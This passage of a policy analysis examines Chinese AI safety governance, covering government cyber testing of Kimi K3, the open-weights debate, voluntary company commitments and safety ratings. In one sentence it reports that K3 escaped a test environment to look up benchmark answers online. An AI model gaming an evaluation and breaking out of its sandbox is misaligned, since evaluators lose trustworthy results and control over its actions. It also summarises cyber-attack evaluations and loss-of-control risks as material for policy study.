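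K3 went through more outside testing. In July 2026, four days before its weights were due, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave K3 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. No similar government test of K3.1 Pro appears to have come out before its weights did.

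The K3 results also show why Moonshot's 81 per cent is hard to interpret. K3 took control of the target in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the V8 tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. K3.1 Pro might score far below 81 per cent on the government institutes' test, or it might have crossed whatever threshold governments would have chosen. A joint test before publication, of the kind the London signatories wanted, could have made this much clearer.

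Moonshot's filtering resembles a London proposal, but the London text recommends filtering for biology, and testing and delay for cyberattacks. Filtering also predates the meeting. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from the training data of its open-weight model the previous August.

No evidence connects Moonshot's decision to IDAIS, and the company had other reasons to act. In August, K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the launch, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. Moonshot was also already under scrutiny in Washington, where the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

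K3.1 Pro isn't a good test of the London remedy either. The signatories wanted filtering at the pre-training stage, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it probably kept what K3 had learned in pre-training. Hacking may also be harder to filter out, because a model needs to understand bugs to write good code, and that knowledge also helps it exploit them. A developer can more easily remove specialised papers on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at most other work.

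### How far the evidence supports the London warnings

The London signatories warned that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". That year ends in April 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

Tests of K3 give it some support. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers concluded that, once someone gives it initial access, K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. An attack on a hospital or power grid with a competent security team would be much harder.

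In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

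This supports the signatories' claim that AI would let more people attack at greater scale, but it does not show that those people have state-level abilities. The centre's finding also makes basic protection of hospitals, utilities and companies look more urgent than any single restriction on models. The London signatories put protection of critical infrastructure first in their list. Restrictions matter more if later models can find attacks that ordinary security practice does not stop. Resale of access is a separate problem for the signatories, because identity checks do little if an approved customer can pass an account to someone else.

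The evidence on biological misuse is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The paper came out in February 2026, two months before the London meeting, so the signatories could have taken it into account.

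The London signatories said that models from mid-2025 could help non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work", and that controlled studies had found a substantial benefit in writing virology protocols. They did not claim that AI already enables novices to make a biological weapon. A model can improve a written protocol without helping a beginner carry it out, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. The trial might have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models that were almost a year old when the signatories met, but it is still the more direct evidence about novices in a laboratory. The London case for biological restrictions rests mostly on the expectation that models will keep improving, whereas the case for cyber restrictions is supported by attacks that have already happened.

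### The case for publishing weights

American companies have also defended open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM backed an open letter against restrictions, and TechRadar reported that OpenAI signed it too. According to AI News, the letter compares open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. On this view, publishing weights brings AI to hospitals, farms and factories that would otherwise depend on a few rich laboratories. Users can adapt a model to their own needs and keep confidential data on their own machines.

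The letter's supporters also argue that open weights preserve competition. If only a handful of companies offer advanced models, customers face higher prices and find it harder to switch suppliers, as SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* sets out. Some signatories have money at stake, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is especially strong for countries that have no leading AI company of their own.

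Open release also allows more people to examine a model. At the 2024 Shanghai forum, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said transparency makes scientific peer review easier and helps researchers improve datasets. Moonshot argues that open models also help security, because organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old programs that security specialists rarely look at.

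The London signatories did not propose a ban on open weights. They said that delays are "not necessarily permanent", and their cyber thresholds would not apply to less capable models. Their plan for early access responds directly to Moonshot, because it would let defenders use a strong hacking model before attackers got it. Independent auditors and government testers could also examine a model before publication, although far fewer people would see it than if anyone could download it.

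Their answer on competition is less complete. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access to the benefits", but neither they nor the London signatories explained how to keep a few closed developers from gaining power in the meantime. The Oxford proposal would also burden smaller developers. It would require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, so a start-up that adapted a registered model might have to register its own version.

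Early access also depends on who qualifies as a validated defender. Large software companies and national security agencies would probably qualify. A small hospital running an old records system might not, and even if it did, it might have nobody able to use the model. The hospital would have to rely on its supplier to find and fix flaws in the system and get the fixes installed before the delay ended. If the supplier had gone out of business, early access for others would not protect the hospital, and an open model would help only if someone at the hospital could use it before an attacker did.

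## Company promises, legal duties and the role of the Chinese state

The London signatories asked for a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone. In their individual statements, the leading Chinese signatories are less definite about compelling companies to act. Chinese companies have so far promised much less than the joint statements ask for.

### Yao, Zhang and Xue in their own names

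Andrew Yao has warned about the dangers of advanced AI but does not appear to have said, in his own name, what companies should do about them. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he compared it to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). He thought the destruction could come from the machines themselves or from malicious people using them. He did not say what companies or regulators should do in either that warning or his 2025 remark about deceptive models.

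Zhang Ya-Qin made more concrete proposals on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, a Beijing conference organised by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), a summary of the panel, records five. Companies would label digital humans and other AI agents, much as publishers label advertisements. Every robot would be linked to a registered person or company, so that investigators could trace responsibility if something went wrong. Regulators would supervise models in tiers according to their field of use. Zhang also called for more investment in risk research and urged countries to uphold the red lines in the Beijing statement, which he had signed that month.

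In June, Zhang (2024) set out the proposals more fully in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"). His tiers depend largely on where people use a model. Medicine and driverless cars would have strict safety standards, and frontier models would also be evaluated for safety, accuracy, speed and use of resources. An early-warning threshold depends instead on what a model can do, wherever people use it. A general chatbot able to help design a pathogen would cross such a threshold but might fall outside Zhang's strictest tier. His rule on tracing responsibility also applies only after harm has occurred, whereas the joint statements require proof of safety beforehand.

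In the essay, Zhang asked companies, national foundations and research institutes to spend at least 10 per cent of their investment in large models on risk research, which makes clear that he meant money rather than staff time. Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says* had reported the same figure from his March speech. He counted research on regulation as well as technical work towards this share, which makes the target easier to reach. His red lines repeat the Beijing bans on copying and power seeking almost word for word, but he named no body to enforce them.

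On the same panel in March 2024, Xue Lan said research had found that companies did not know what worried the government most, while officials did not understand what risks the technology might bring. He recommended "agile governance", in which officials make rules quickly and revise them as they learn, and wanted to encourage companies to regulate themselves. Concordia AI recorded him supporting self-regulation again that July. Companies that regulate themselves can use what they know about their own models, but outsiders still lack that knowledge. The independent audits that Xue endorsed in Venice in September would give outsiders some of it.

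At the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2025, Xue suggested clear red lines for AI applications, according to Ji in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*. At the Capitol Hill meeting in April 2026, Senator Sanders asked him what China was doing to regulate the risks of AI. In the transcript published by Tsinghua University, Xue replied that the government and companies should stop playing cat and mouse and deal with the risks together. He said officials should "avoid using heavy punishment when nudge may work", except where there was a clear danger to the public interest. He cited China's data and cybersecurity laws, its rules for generative AI and the companies' voluntary commitments, and admitted that the system "still has weaknesses and problems".

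His exception could cover a model that helps people build biological weapons, since such a model is a clear danger to the public. Xue could therefore consistently want nudges for most of the industry and a regulator with the power to stop that model. But he did not make this connection for Sanders. He also presented the voluntary commitments as one layer of China's regulatory system and did not suggest that a law should replace them.

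### The commitments of 2024 and 2025

CAICT drafted the first version of these commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded text at the World AI Conference, in a session that CnAISDA hosted.

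CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven clauses. In the first five, which are the same as in 2024, companies promise to set up safety teams under a named leader, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, and tell the public about a model's abilities and limits.

The sixth clause, which used to concern safety research, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing possible misuse. Concordia AI points out that the new wording does not define these risks and drops the earlier references to AI agents and embodied AI, such as robots. A new seventh clause commits companies to international exchanges on safety, public education and skills training.

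Five companies had joined by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The total was still 22 in January 2026, according to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*). It is unclear whether all 22 accepted the expanded text. CAICT counts them as signatories of the 2024 commitments and describes the 2025 framework separately, but Xue told Sanders that leading companies had signed up to the update.

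| Demand in the joint statements | Counterpart in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Safety built into the developer's organisation | A safety team and a named leader |
| Testing before release | Yes, but no requirement for outside testers |
| Red lines for every developer | None; each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines |
| Independent audit | None; companies accept general oversight by "all stakeholders" |
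| One third of research spending on safety | A promise to do safety research, with no share |
| No release without proof of safety | None |
| Delay for the most capable hacking models | None |

A company could keep the testing promise and still release a model that did badly on the tests, because the clause doesn't require any particular result. For open-source releases, companies promise "appropriate" measures. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably qualify, but much weaker measures might too.

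Three Chinese developers have made a more specific promise abroad by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Zhipu at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and 01.AI and MiniMax at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Singer and colleagues, signatories pledge to set concrete risk thresholds that trigger safeguards. This is closer to the Venice statement than anything in the domestic framework, though it is still voluntary.

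### What companies have disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, including the structure of their safety teams, their red-teaming methods and their emergency plans. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and learned little from them about individual companies. CAICT has not yet checked the disclosures. In its January 2026 report, it proposed working with third parties and running controlled trials, partly to make sure that the disclosures are true.

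CAICT warns in the same report that a safety department inside one business unit may be unable to move the rest of a large group, so the existence of a safety team does not show that it can stop a launch. CAICT also had to look abroad for an example of a company with limits on frontier risks, and chose OpenAI, whose framework ties deployment to a model's risk level. It cites Alibaba for its compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

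Outside reviewers gave Chinese developers poor marks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July and graded nine companies. Anthropic had the highest score.

| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | C- | F | D- | F |
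| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D- | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta. This may be partly because Chinese regulation has concentrated on harmful content. Both companies did worst on the extreme risks that IDAIS focuses on. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also received an F overall, so failing grades are not limited to Chinese companies.

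The grades reflect what companies disclose as well as what they do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the seven reviewers relied largely on public documents and company disclosures, and on a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. Either company might do more than it publishes, but both promised in 2024 to disclose their safety measures, so their failure to do so still counts against them. Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) lists two IDAIS signatories, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, among the reviewers.

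### CAICT and CnAISDA

Some of the people who ask for strict duties in China also run the voluntary scheme. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement. That meeting ended with a call for global red lines, and the next day their institute presented a commitments framework without any.

The two signed as individuals, while CAICT needed a text that competing companies would accept. Wei had also argued for outside testing a year earlier, at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai, saying that third-party testers provide a public good and can reduce companies' safety costs. CAICT already tests models and could become such a tester for the commitments, but it would then be checking companies whose cooperation it needs to keep the scheme going. CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their support in its January report. The Venice signatories wanted independent auditors, who would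 need more distance from the companies than CAICT has.

CnAISDA, which Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi help lead, has even less power over companies. It debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, a separate budget or plans to test models. Some members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but they did so before the network existed.

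### What the state already requires

Chinese regulators can already delay a product's launch. Before companies offer generative AI services to the public, they must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities. They must also label what their models generate. Singer and colleagues describe the assessments under the 2023 rules as mainly a way to prevent politically sensitive content. A model that gives acceptable answers about politics could still be able to copy itself or break into a bank's computer systems. The authorities therefore have some of the procedures that the Oxford statement calls for, but use them mainly for a different purpose.

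The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), issued by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, comes closer to the scientists' concerns. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. It also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach a certain threshold, and requiring protection throughout their life cycle. A second version followed in September 2025. But the framework is guidance and does not give a regulator the power to reject a safety case.

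At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, as MIRI quotes him. In the official text in People's Daily (2026), the first of his four proposals was about innovation and encouraged open-source development.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) says leading developers should conduct research "with prudence", add necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It includes no test for whether a company has done so. On open source, it calls for respect for "the independent choices of enterprises", which would be hard to reconcile with a compulsory delay before publishing model weights.

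### Independent pressure or a line the state favours

The scientists may be pressing companies and the government from outside. They have asked for duties that the state has not imposed, and official texts have sometimes used similar language later. Zhang presented the Beijing red lines at a State Council forum in March 2024, and in September TC260 listed self-replication and seeking external power among the risks of AI. CnAISDA's launch document later called for ways to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is close to the Beijing signatories' wording. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders.

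The timing does not prove influence, because TC260 could have drawn on the same international research as the scientists. Xue advises the State Council and Fu is a former vice minister, so "outside" is also a poor description of them. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, has links to industry as well. It wrote a draft paper on China's approach to AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, with Alibaba, a company that the IDAIS demands would cover.

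The scientists may instead be promoting a position the state already favours. The science ministry published norms calling for human control of AI in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. China Daily (2025) reported that senior officials called for legal "red lines" for AI at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Three months later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which a People's Daily commentator asked Zeng Yi why safety should come first. State media would probably not promote a campaign the leadership disliked.

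Fu's position on open source also suits Chinese companies. In the February 2025 article where she introduced CnAISDA, she accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. She was replying to Bengio, who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements with her. In the remarks described above, Yao, Zhang and Xue do not criticise any Chinese company by name.

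Singer and colleagues make a narrower claim about motive. They argue that the government's backing for CnAISDA probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. Differences between the network's English and Chinese texts support them:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the network | Safety comes before development | Development comes before safety |
| Launch document of February 2025 | "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks | Give early warning of such systems, with no mention of thresholds |
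| Commitments framework of July 2025 | Commitments help gain the trust of "the international community" | Commitments help gain the trust of society |

Some of this may be loose translation, but in all three cases the English is better suited to a foreign audience. Even so, a government that wants recognition abroad can end up with obligations at home. Foreign institutes can ask CnAISDA for test results, and CnAISDA's leaders can use those requests to argue for more testing in China.

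The 2021 norms are also weaker evidence for the second view than they seem, because Xue chaired the advisory body that wrote them and so helped draft part of the state's position on human control. Agreement between the scientists and officials on that principle is therefore little evidence of who influenced whom. The demands that would require companies to spend money or time are a better test, and the scientists have made little progress on those.

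In June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested watching for concrete commitments at the World AI Conference that July. The conference held its first plenary session devoted to safety, and an official from the state planning agency confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA had government support. But the companies' new promises were a vague clause on frontier risks and another on international cooperation. The scientists clearly have access to officials and may have changed how officials talk about AI, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what Chinese developers must do.

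Suspicion of the United States could make the stricter demands harder to adopt. Dong, who works at the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads, wants third parties to run repeatable tests on models before release. But he complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy, protecting some companies and shutting out others. The Venice signatories, including Fu, used those terms to set out what developers should have to prove.
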